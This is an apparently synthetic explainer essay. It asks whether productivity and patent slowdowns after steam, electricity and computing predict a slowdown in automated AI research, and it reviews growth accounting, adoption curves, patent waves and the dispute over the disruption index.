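# Do slowdowns after past general-purpose technologies predict a slowdown in automated AI research?

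## General-purpose technologies and the inference from their history

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Each brought rapid gains that later faded, and many fields of research now need far more effort than they once did to keep up the same pace. AI systems have begun to do part of AI research. Some people infer from the history of earlier technologies that this work will also slow down, while others think that history is a poor guide.

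Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995) introduced the definition, which requires wide use, continual improvement and follow-on invention. These reinforce one another. Cheaper transistors made it worthwhile to put electronics into toys and, later, to build smartphones. The makers of those products bought more chips, which gave chip companies a reason to improve the chips again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) describes this as a reinforcing cycle between the core technology and the many sectors that apply it. Earlier general-purpose technologies therefore also had feedback that drove their own improvement.

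### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

How long an invention keeps raising growth depends on what kind of invention it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions into three classes, each named after an example.

The light bulb is an example of an invention with a level effect, which raises output once. When cheap bulbs came on sale, workplaces gradually adopted them, and workers saw better and had fewer accidents. Productivity grew faster than usual during adoption. Once every workplace had electric light, growth fell back to its old rate, though output per hour stayed higher than it would have been. Suppose output per hour grows 2% a year, and electric light adds a total of 5% over ten years of adoption. Growth runs at about 2.5% for that decade and then returns to 2%. A century later, output per hour is still 5% above where it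 would have been. A growth effect raises the growth rate itself. If growth goes from 2% to 2.5% and stays there, output per hour after a century is about 63% higher than it would have been.

The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electric current, represents general-purpose technologies. In older factories, belts carried power from a steam engine to the machines. Wires and motors wasted less energy than belts, and that saving was a level effect, like the light bulb's. Electric drive also let owners arrange their factories more freely, and the new layouts brought a further gain. Baily and colleagues describe the long boost from such a technology as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. On their account, the boost lasts as long as follow-on inventions keep arriving.

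The microscope represents a class of inventions that make research itself more productive, each called an "invention of a method of invention." The economist Zvi Griliches used the phrase in 1957 for the breeding technique behind hybrid corn. The technique let breeders create many varieties, each suited to its own locality, and they could also apply it to other crops. Baily and colleagues credit this class of inventions with a sustained rise in growth, because each one lowers the cost of later discoveries.

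That last claim holds only if research productivity, which economists define as the proportional improvement researchers obtain per unit of effort, stays constant. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) points out that extra research effort raises growth permanently only under this condition, and the same is true of a tool that lets each researcher do the work of two. If each improvement takes more effort than the one before, even a tool like the microscope speeds up discovery only for a while.

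The classes can overlap. Lenses had a direct use in spectacles before they opened up new sciences through the microscope and the telescope. The OncoMouse, a mouse engineered for cancer research, changed biomedical work but has no use in aerospace engineering, so Cockburn and colleagues count it as an invention of a method of invention with narrow application. They give digital computing as an example of a technology that was both general and a research tool, and add that economists poorly understand the dynamics of this combination. Any forecast from history has few past cases of it to draw on.

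Generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, may be another general-purpose technology. It most clearly meets the criterion of continual improvement. Through 2024, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months. Wide use is harder to establish. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), a later version of the study by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports a Census Bureau figure of roughly 17% of US firms using AI in March 2026. A McKinsey survey that included many large corporations put the share at 88% a few months earlier.

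The case for AI as a microscope rests mostly on signs that researchers use it. Scientists' share of the prompts sent to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is about seven times their share of employment, but this doesn't show how much more they discover. Early drafts of the 2025 paper also cited a study reporting much faster discovery in materials science, but the study author's institution later questioned its veracity. In the published version, Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI could be both a general-purpose technology and an invention of a method of invention. They also warn that the growth effects of earlier information technology may be fading, in which case AI would have to make up for that loss before overall growth could rise.

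### Three meanings of "slowdown"

People who say that progress slowed may mean any of three things. They may mean that productivity, measured as output per hour or per unit of all inputs combined, grows by a smaller percentage each year than it used to. They may mean that inventors produce fewer new things, or things that differ less from what already existed. Or they may mean that research productivity falls, with each researcher achieving less.

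Computer chips show how far apart these can move. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. According to Bloom and colleagues, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end as in the early 1970s. Their accounting is simple:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

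Chips kept improving at a steady rate while research effort rose 18-fold, so progress per researcher fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. That is a decline in research productivity of 6.8% a year. For much of the same period, from 1973 to 1996, productivity in the US economy as a whole grew slowly.

Falling research productivity therefore does not imply slower progress, because research effort can grow enough to hold the pace, as it did at chip companies. An argument that predicts slower progress from falling research productivity must also claim that research effort will stop growing fast enough.

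### What automated AI research means

In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the work of improving AI systems, such as writing code, proposing ideas, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a related term, recursive self-improvement, for the whole range from humans doing almost everything to AI doing everything, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. In contrast, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which it says has not yet been achieved.

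Partial automation is well under way. At Anthropic the proportion of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, a figure that appears in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

A developer can improve an AI system by training it with more computing power (compute), or by finding a better algorithm that produces a more capable model from the same compute. Only a better algorithm raises productivity in the economist's sense, since it yields more from the same inputs. The usual measure of this productivity is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about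 sixfold a year, which means that developers need around one sixth as much training compute to reach the same capability as they did the year before.

Compute has grown quickly too. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The rise in AI capabilities over those years thus came partly from better ideas and partly from a much larger budget.

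Automated researchers could affect algorithms and hardware at very different speeds. A developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, including in the AI systems that do the research, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. For this reason, Chan and colleagues focus on acceleration through software alone, and most of the dispute about automated AI research concerns algorithms, with compute growing slowly or not at all.

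The two are not fully separate, because many algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run but might improve it by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who measures progress only at the larger size will credit the algorithm with a gain that partly depended on more compute. Davidson thinks this error is small if companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

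### The inference, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the argument from history runs as follows:

1. Past general-purpose technologies brought rapid gains, and the gains later slowed.
2. Identifiable causes produced the slowing. The main candidates are saturated adoption, the exhaustion of easy ideas, and inputs that stayed fixed while others grew.
3. The same causes act on automated AI research, strongly enough to slow it.
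4. Therefore automated AI research will slow too.

Premise 2 names the causes of past slowdowns, which makes it possible to check whether each cause is present in automated AI research. Without it, the argument would only extrapolate from a short list of technologies, with no way to determine whether the next one belongs on the list. The answer may differ from one cause to another. An economy can run out of workplaces that lack electric light, for example, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be in a laboratory whose AI systems are improving their own algorithms.

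The argument also has to use "slow" in the same sense throughout. Evidence that each researcher achieves less supports a forecast that each unit of automated research effort will achieve less, but the case of chips shows that it does not by itself support a forecast that algorithmic efficiency will grow more slowly.

The conclusion that progress will slow is also of little interest without a date or a level of capability. Hardly anyone expects progress in AI to accelerate forever. Ord suggests that the early part of explosive growth may be the start of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, but that the levelling off might come only after capabilities have risen by many orders of magnitude. A slowdown that late would fit the conclusion without ruling out a period of very fast change before it.

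People argue about the details of premises 1 and 2, but the main dispute is over premise 3. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a sceptical history of long-term technological forecasts, cites slowing progress in chips, agriculture and cancer research as a sign that the pattern may be more universal than people had thought. If it is, there is no obvious reason to expect AI research to be an exception. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the inputs differ. Research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. On this view, the past slowdowns happened in fields where researchers were scarce and their numbers grew slowly, and automation would remove that constraint.

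Chan and colleagues list diminishing returns among the forces that push against acceleration, and they accept that older technologies also had feedback loops. Better chips, for example, ran better chip-design tools, but those tools left most of the work of producing the next generation to engineers. They argue that AI may differ in how much of that work AI systems could take over.

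## Productivity growth after steam, electricity and computing

In the productivity statistics, steam, electricity and computing each made their largest contribution to growth only after decades of use, and contributed less afterwards. Past technologies are therefore a precedent for rapid gains that later slow, but an early burst of gains from AI would not repeat their pattern.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but many British manufacturers kept their water wheels for another two generations. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker between 1760 and 1910. He counted gains from firms installing more steam power per worker and from steam power becoming cheaper.

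Crafts estimated the first contribution, from extra steam engines, by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by the engines' share of national income. From 1870 to 1910 steam power per worker grew 3.9% a year and the engines' share was 2.2%, so the extra engines added about 0.09 percentage points a year to productivity growth. He estimated the second contribution from users' savings. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell by £3.90 over those forty years, after adjustment for inflation. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved 1.84% of GDP, or about 0.05 points a year.

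The same calculation for each period, with railways added, gives these contributions in percentage points a year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam made its largest contribution to productivity growth some 80 years after Watt's patent, long after the period most people associate with the industrial revolution. The early engines were expensive to run. Watt's engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a mid-nineteenth-century high-pressure engine did with 5. High pressure needed stronger boilers, and textile mills could not use it economically until the early 1840s. In 1830 steam had only just come to supply as much power as water, and steam engines made up about 1.5%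 of Britain's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used any.

The fall in steam's contribution to productivity growth after 1870 came entirely from railways. Railway capital per worker grew 22.8% a year between 1830 and 1850, when companies were laying the first main lines, and 0.4% a year after 1870, when most of the investment was over. Stationary steam engines added slightly more to growth after 1870 than before.

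Crafts rejects the claim by some economists that the decline of steam caused a slowdown in late Victorian Britain. Productivity growth from steam fell by only about 0.1 percentage points, and he and his colleagues had earlier found that the supposed slowdown in the whole economy largely disappears under statistical testing. Steam did follow the slow, fast, slow pattern, but its contribution was never large enough for its decline to slow the British economy much.

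### Electricity

The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) traced the subsequent growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in US manufacturing. Productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, and by about 2% a year between 1929 and 1937.

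Factory owners at first used electricity much as they had used steam. Under group drive, one motor turned a shaft that powered a group of machines. Many owners had older plants that still worked well and would have lost money by scrapping them, so they added motors to the equipment they had. Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor. A firm could then put up a light, single-storey building with no overhead shafts, place the machines in the order in which materials moved, and alter one department without stopping the others. These changes required a new factory, and many firms built one only in the 1920s, when conditions were good for investment.

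Cheaper electricity also helped. Its real price fell substantially after about 1914, as utilities built large power stations and joined them into regional networks. Electricity supplied just over half of the power in US factories in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, so about half the conversion had taken place before productivity accelerated. David and Wright attribute much of the later gain to reorganisation, which firms could not carry out until they had new buildings and new ways of managing work. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing branches, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

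Economists disagree about when the fast phase peaked. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) argues that it peaked between 1929 and 1941, despite the Great Depression. Earlier estimates had compared 1929 with 1937, when 14.3% of the labour force was still unemployed. Because productivity tends to look poor when firms run below capacity, Field compared 1929 with 1941, when employment had recovered further but war production was still small. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) restates the argument and estimates that productivity outside farming and government grew by almost 3% a year. He credits new roads, bridges and dams, the completion of factory electrification, and a rise in research staff from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940.

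Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, adjusted for the improving education of the workforce and got a lower estimate of productivity growth for 1929–41, 1.86% a year, compared with 1.98% for 1948–60 and 2.21% for 1960–73. On their figures, the fastest growth came about eighty years after the first power stations.

The longer series follows the same pattern. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the inventions of 1870 to 1970 had a greater effect than any before or since. Bakker and colleagues report his estimates that US total factor productivity grew 0.46% a year from 1890 to 1920, 1.89% from 1920 to 1970, and 0.64% from 1970 to 2014.

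### Computing

By the end of the 1940s, engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design, and the cost of computing had begun to fall steadily. Baily and colleagues note that the productivity surge economists attribute to information technology came about fifty years later. *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* estimates that before this surge, the trend growth of US output per hour fell from 2.75% in early 1962 to 1.25% in late 1979. It then recovered to 2.45% in 2002.

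The economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, answered with the history of electricity, whose gains had also come after a long delay. Another, simpler reason was that in 1979 computers and office machines provided about 1.5% of the services that US businesses got from their durable equipment, so even very fast improvement in them could add little to the total. According to David and Wright, the share had reached 18.4% by 1992.

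To compare computing with steam, Crafts used Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel's estimates of how much information technology added to US labour productivity growth outside farming. It contributed 0.68 of the 1.36 percentage points of annual growth in 1974–90, 0.87 of 1.54 in 1991–95 and 1.79 of 2.43 in 1996–2001, so it can account for the whole acceleration of the late 1990s. Even before 1990, when computing seemed to be adding little, it contributed more each year than steam ever had. It looked disappointing partly because productivity growth from other sources was weak.

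The fast phase was short. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Gordon's book, total factor productivity has grown more slowly since 2004 than it did even during the 1970–96 slowdown. Computer hardware kept improving. A $349 graphics processor in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 one in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. Baily and colleagues calculate that the price of this kind of computing fell by 24% a year over the period. A technology's contribution to national productivity can therefore shrink while the technology is still improving rapidly.

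### How full adoption ends the gains

One cause of fading gains is saturation, when everyone who can use the technology already does, as happened with the light bulb. The technology's contribution to national growth in a given year depends on how many firms adopt it that year.

Suppose that adopting a technology raises a firm's output by 0.20 in natural logarithms, which is about 22%. (Economists like logarithms here because successive gains add up.) Adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last few firms convert, and it takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of the economy. In any year,

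contribution to growth = gain from adopting × share of the economy that adopts that year

The standard S-curve is the logistic. If F is the share that has adopted, the share adopting per year is k × F × (1 − F), where k sets the speed. For adoption to rise from 10% to 90% in 20 years, k must be about 0.22. F × (1 − F) peaks at 0.25, when F is one half, so the contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.20 × 0.22 × 0.25, or about 1.1 percentage points a year.

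| Year | Share that has adopted | Contribution to growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 15 | 75% | 0.8 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.4 |
| 30 | 99% | 0.05 |

The contribution then falls to zero, even though researchers in this example have not run out of ideas and may be inventing as fast as ever.

The example holds the technology itself fixed. If engineers keep improving it, the improvements add a second source of growth, equal to the share of the economy that has adopted it multiplied by the yearly increase in the gain. Suppose they add 0.01 to the gain every year. Once adoption is complete, growth from new users ends, but the technology still contributes one percentage point a year for as long as the improvements continue.

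Railways fit the simple saturation account well, because most of their contribution came while companies were building the network. Electricity fits less well. It reached half of factory power in 1919, so if every factory had gained the same amount from its motors, the years before then should have brought about as much growth as the years after. They brought far less, because the larger gain came from unit drive and redesigned factories, which spread later. In effect there were two S-curves, and the adoption of electric power was well advanced before the adoption of these later changes began to matter. Saturation may also explain why computing's contribution faded after 2004, but the productivity figures alone can't distinguish it from other causes.

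### Two per cent a year through every new technology

The surges are hard to see over a longer period. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average for 150 years. Over that time Americans adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. There were deviations, most obviously the Depression and the recovery from it, but no lasting change in the trend.

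This is compatible with the large swings in productivity growth described above. Total factor productivity is only one source of growth in income per person, which also depends on how much capital firms install, how well educated workers are and how many hours they work.

The 2% figure can be read in two ways. One is that new technologies, however impressive, have never raised the long-run growth rate, so AI probably won't either. The other, which Jones offers as a possibility and calls pessimistic, is that growth would have slowed without the great inventions. AI would then be the latest of these inventions and would keep growth at 2% for a while longer.

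The S-curve example shows how the second reading could work. Suppose that a new technology like the one in the table starts to spread every ten years. Each one adds a surge in growth that peaks at 1.1 percentage points and then fades, but the surges overlap and add up to almost exactly 2% growth every year. If inventors stopped producing such technologies, growth would fall close to zero over the next few decades. If one arrived every five years, growth would be 4% a year. Growth can therefore stay at 2% while each technology's contribution rises and fades, but only if new technologies keep arriving at the same rate.

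The trend line alone is not enough to tell which reading is right, since both predict the same line. Choosing between them would require knowing how fast the economy would have grown without electricity or computers, which no one can observe. The readings also have different implications for AI. If a steady flow of inventions keeps growth at 2%, a technology that increased that flow could raise growth.

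A sceptic could reasonably reply that many of the earlier inventions also automated parts of research, as Jones observes in a passage quoted by the Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, and growth still did not accelerate. Jones nevertheless considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though slowly at first, because the tasks that machines still can't do will hold back the rest.

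Economy-wide growth is a poor measure of progress within one field. Jones estimates that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but a chart of income per person gives no sign of this increase.

### A few cases, chosen in hindsight

Three technologies are a small sample, and three may not be the right count. Some economists have drawn up much longer lists, which include the waterwheel, the railway, the laser and the factory system. David and Wright worry that history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some items on such lists are parts of a larger revolution.

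The classic examples all slowed down eventually, which is not very surprising given how people choose them. Historians usually recognise a general-purpose technology once most of the economy has adopted it, when little adoption is left to come. Technologies that are still spreading can't yet show a slowdown, and those that never spread are left off the list. The examples also aren't independent of one another, because power stations used steam to generate electricity, computers run on electricity, and most of the measurements come from Britain and the United States.

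Each surge also has rival explanations. The US boom of the 1920s followed the end of mass immigration from Europe. Industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Firms were investing heavily, and more young people were finishing high school. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and the new labour market together.

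Productivity growth in British manufacturing also rose, from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. It was faster after 1929, when most of the national grid was built, whereas US growth was slower after 1929. This timing supports the view that electricity contributed to growth. But the British increase was much smaller than the American one, even though British factories were about as electrified as American ones by the end of the 1930s, so electricity can't have been the whole cause of the American boom.

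Gordon attributes the high growth of the mid-twentieth century to four groups of great inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and communication and entertainment. Bakker and colleagues calculated that these account for just under 40% of US total factor productivity growth between 1899 and 1941. Much of the rest came from industries such as construction, farming and food. With benefits that spilled over into other industries included, the share could reach 55% in the 1930s. Either way, the four groups leave a large part of the rise unexplained, and perhaps a large part of the later fall too.

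Field argues that US manufacturing productivity dropped sharply between 1941 and 1945, because firms had to switch to unfamiliar products and often ran short of materials. After the war they stopped making most of those products, so much of what they had learned was no longer useful. This contradicts a common account in which firms learned to produce efficiently while making ships and aircraft, and this learning led to the prosperity that followed.

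The main rival explanation for the most recent slowdown is weak demand after the financial crisis. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, lists it alongside Gordon's view that inventors had already made the easiest innovations. The crisis can't have started the slowdown, which began around 2004, several years earlier, but it may well have prolonged it.

Finally, the estimates depend on how growth is measured. An earlier set of Gordon's estimates, which Field reproduces, put US productivity growth at 1.14% a year for 1891–1913. The later set gives 0.46% for 1890–1920. The dates and methods differ, but the opening phase looks much less slow in the earlier set. Crafts estimates that the US method of adjusting prices for quality adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to computing's measured contribution.

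The delay before productivity gains is better established than the later slowdown, because it appears in all three cases and historians can explain it in detail. Growth did slow later, but the causes are less certain and the timing varied widely. Steam made its largest contribution for about twenty years and computing for less than ten, while the long American boom lasted about fifty. David and Wright, who did much to popularise the comparison between electricity and computers, warned against using it to predict the course of later growth. Two technologies can produce similar curves by coincidence, and the path of a new one depends on business and policy decisions that nobody has made yet.

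### Saturated use and the pace of research

Once the market is saturated and every firm that wants an AI system has one, adoption will stop adding to national productivity growth, as happened with railways, but the people or AI systems improving the technology need not slow down. The cost of a steam horsepower halved between 1870 and 1910, after steam's contribution to growth had peaked, and graphics processors improved rapidly after the computing surge had ended. Productivity statistics measure the effect of inventions in use, so they, like patent counts, are an indirect guide to the rate of invention.

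Saturation could indirectly cause a shortage of research inputs. Developers pay for research partly out of sales, so if sales stopped growing, they might have less to spend on computing power.

AI is also a tool within the laboratory, and its use there can saturate. AI may eventually do every laboratory task it can do, and the gains from handing it more tasks would then end. Adoption was still far from complete at Anthropic in August 2026.

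The result would differ from the one in the table because a laboratory produces improvements. If a laboratory finds ten equally valuable improvements a year, and all its researchers adopt a tool that raises their output by 22%, it will find about twelve a year. That pace will continue after adoption is complete, so the technology it works on will keep improving at the faster rate, provided that research productivity stays constant.

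In AI research, some of those improvements also go into the AI systems that researchers use. Each better system can raise a laboratory's output again, even after every researcher uses one. Full adoption alone would therefore not stop the acceleration. It would stop if the difficulty of finding new improvements grew faster than better systems could offset, or if the laboratory ran short of something the systems can't supply.

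## What patents and papers show as a technology ages

Patents and scientific papers appear much sooner after a discovery than productivity gains do, so they are better evidence of whether inventions become fewer or less novel as a technology ages. Patents show bursts of invention in the electricity and computing eras, and the earlier bursts ended. Across science and technology, new work seems to break with older work less often than it once did. Researchers dispute the size of that change, and part of it may come from overcrowded fields rather than a shortage of ideas.

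### Patent counts in the electricity and computing eras

If inventors respond to a new general-purpose technology by finding uses for it, patenting should rise as the technology spreads and fall once they have found most of the uses. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared the spread of electricity and computing with the number of patents the United States issued per million people each year from 1790 to 2002. They dated the start of each era to when the median industry got 1% of its factory power from electricity (1894) or had 1% of its capital stock in computers (1971). They dated the end to when adoption levelled off, which happened around 1930 for electricity and had not yet happened for computing when they wrote.

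They found that patents per person surged between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977. On this reading, electricity brought a burst of patenting followed by a decline, and computing brought a stronger burst that was still under way in 2002.

The first burst is less clear than the second. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) plots a similar series and describes patents per person as essentially flat from 1870 to 1930, with a dip over the next fifty years. The total also covers inventions of every kind, so electricity may not have caused the rise or the fall. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that patenting slowed during the Civil War and the Second World War and picked up afterwards, perhaps because inventors waited for a better time to launch new products.

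In *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (GPT here means general-purpose technology), Petralia (2017) separated electrical and electronic patents from other US patents. Their share of the total rose from 1.9% in 1860 to 6.5% in 1890, despite a small dip around 1870, then fell to 5.3% in 1900 before reaching 9.6% in 1930. The data stop in 1930, so they can't show whether electrical invention declined afterwards.

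Patenting can also rise because the law makes patents more valuable. Jovanovic and Rousseau doubt that this explains the recent surge. They cite Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner, who found that the surge of the 1990s was worldwide and did not follow changes in individual countries' patent policies. Trademarks, which patent law does not govern, followed a similar path. But *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data* (Hall and Trajtenberg, 2004) describes how some large semiconductor firms built up stocks of patents after the mid-1980s to fend off lawsuits and bargain with rivals over licences. At least some of the growth in computing patents therefore reflects legal tactics.

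### Whether electricity patents look general-purpose

A simple count gives every patent the same weight, although almost half of all patents receive one citation or none, and fewer than one in a thousand receive more than 100. Economists therefore also study which later patents cite an earlier one. Patents in many different fields should cite an invention that belongs to a general-purpose technology. Hall and Trajtenberg use a measure called generality:

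generality = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of citations from each field

If all of a patent's citations come from one field, its generality is 0. If they come equally from four fields, it is 1 − 4 × 0.25², or 0.75.

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied citation measures of this kind to patents held by publicly traded companies in the 1920s. According to Petralia, they rejected the hypothesis that electricity was a general-purpose technology. Because the patents come from a single decade, the result doesn't show whether electrical invention rose and then fell. It does raise doubts about either electricity as the standard example of a general-purpose technology or the citation measures used to test it.

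There are good reasons to doubt the method. The US patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. Kelly and colleagues point out that Bell's 1876 telephone patent has no recorded citation before 1956 and had only ten by 2018. Recorded citations to a 1920s patent mostly show what inventors still thought worth citing a generation or more later, when many people took electrical techniques for granted. Petralia used measures from the patents' own time and concluded that electricity did fit the definition. He also found that the spread of electrical invention raised incomes and wages in US counties. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* argues that patents are the wrong evidence for effects on productivity. It uses evidence from Swedish industry, where electrification clearly raised output per unit of energy in the broad branches that used electricity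 for several purposes.

The same measures work better for computing. From the 780 most-cited US patents granted between 1967 and 1999, Hall and Trajtenberg picked out 20 that looked most like parts of a general-purpose technology, and 18 of them concerned information and communication technology. Average generality fell steeply from about 1993, but this was because their data ended in 2002, not because computing patents were becoming more specialised. More than half of a patent's citations arrive in the first six years after the application. Recent patents had not had that long, so they had fewer citations and less chance of being cited from many fields.

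### Waves of breakthrough patents

Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 instead of using citations. They defined an important patent as one that differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones.

They first gave more weight to words and phrases that had been rarer in earlier patents, so "alternating current" counts heavily in Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent, one of the first to use the phrase. They then scored the similarity of pairs of patents from 0, for no terms in common, to 1, for the same terms in the same proportions. Finally, they divided each patent's total similarity to patents of the next ten years by its total similarity to patents of the previous five. Tesla's patent has a high ratio. A 1990 General Motors patent for an alternating-current ignition system also resembles later patents, but its ratio is lower because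 it resembles earlier ones just as much.

Language changes over time, so they subtracted the average score for each year. They called the top 10% of the adjusted scores breakthroughs and counted breakthroughs per head of population. The count has three waves:

| Wave | Main technologies |
|---|---|
| 1870–1880 | Telephone, electric light, railways |
| 1920–1935 | Chemicals, plastics, electricity |
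| 1985 to the end of the data in 2010 | Computing, genetics, telecommunications |

This is the best patent evidence for bursts that later fade, since two of the waves clearly ended. But the waves do not match technologies one to one. Electricity contributed to two waves about fifty years apart, so inventors had not exhausted it when the first wave ended. The third wave was still going in 2010, although US productivity growth had slowed around 2004, so a lack of breakthrough patents in computing is unlikely to have caused that slowdown.

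The method has some independent support. Kelly and colleagues compiled a list of about 250 historically famous patents, which on average ranked above 74% of all patents on their measure but above only 54% by citations. Productivity also tended to grow faster in the decade after years with many breakthroughs. But some famous inventions, including pasteurisation and Morse code, score in the bottom fifth. Subtracting each year's average would also remove most of the difference between two years, even if every patent in one were more important than every patent in the other. The waves show how many patents stood out from the ordinary patents of their time, which is not quite the same as the total amount of invention.

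### The disruption index

Individual technologies could rise and fall without changing the overall pace of invention, if new ones replaced old ones quickly enough. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, looked for a change across all fields. They used a disruption index, which measures whether later researchers treat a new work as replacing its predecessors or adding to them.

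The predecessors are the works that the new paper cites. The index sorts later papers into those that cite only the new paper, those that cite it together with its predecessors, and those that cite only the predecessors:

disruption index = (papers citing only the new one − papers citing both) ÷ all papers in the three groups

Suppose that of ten later papers, six cite only the new paper, two cite it together with its predecessors, and two cite only the predecessors. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.4. It ranges from −1, when every later paper cites the new paper with its predecessors, to 1, when every later paper cites only the new one.

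Park and colleagues counted citations over the five years after publication. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later biologists had little reason to cite the models it replaced. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to build a method for calculating the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel prizes.

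The final version of the study, published in 2023, covers 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, as Sarica and Luo (2024), in *The Innovation Paradox*, report. The average index fell in every broad field. These are the smallest and largest falls for papers and for patents:

| Field | First year | Index then | Index in 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 1945 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 91.9% |
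| Papers, physical sciences | 1945 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 1980 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 78.7% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 91.5% |

Research can still be producing new things when the average is zero. The average can be zero because later authors cite a typical paper with its predecessors as often as without them, or because most of them cite only the predecessors.

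Park and colleagues found a similar change in language. Verbs such as "produce", "form" and "make" were common in the titles of early papers and patents, and "improve", "enhance" and "use" later took their place. The ratio of different words to total words in titles also fell. This second result is weaker evidence, because any growing collection of text repeats its common words more often.

Meanwhile, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed. If a field publishes 100 such papers a year while its total output grows from 10,000 papers to 100,000, their share falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the average index is likely to fall too. The field still produces major new work at the same rate, but it takes many more papers. Chip companies similarly used ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace.

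### The dispute over the decline

Critics have argued that much of the fall comes from the data, and they object mainly to records with missing references. In the example above, suppose the database has lost the new paper's reference list. The new paper then seems to have no predecessors, so the two papers that cite only the predecessors drop out of the calculation, and the other eight all seem to cite the new paper alone. The index rises from 0.4 to 8 ÷ 8 = 1, the highest possible score. If such records are common in the early years and rare later, the average will fall even if research has not changed.

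Holst and colleagues (2024) reported in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that this had happened. Records with no references had become a smaller share of the total, and most of the original documents the researchers checked did contain references. A plotting error had also hidden the large group of records with a score of exactly 1.

Park and colleagues tested their result by shuffling citations at random, and found that real papers became less and less disruptive relative to the shuffled ones. But the shuffling kept the number of references in each record the same, so a record with no references still scored 1. Holst and colleagues found that the shuffled networks also showed the decline.

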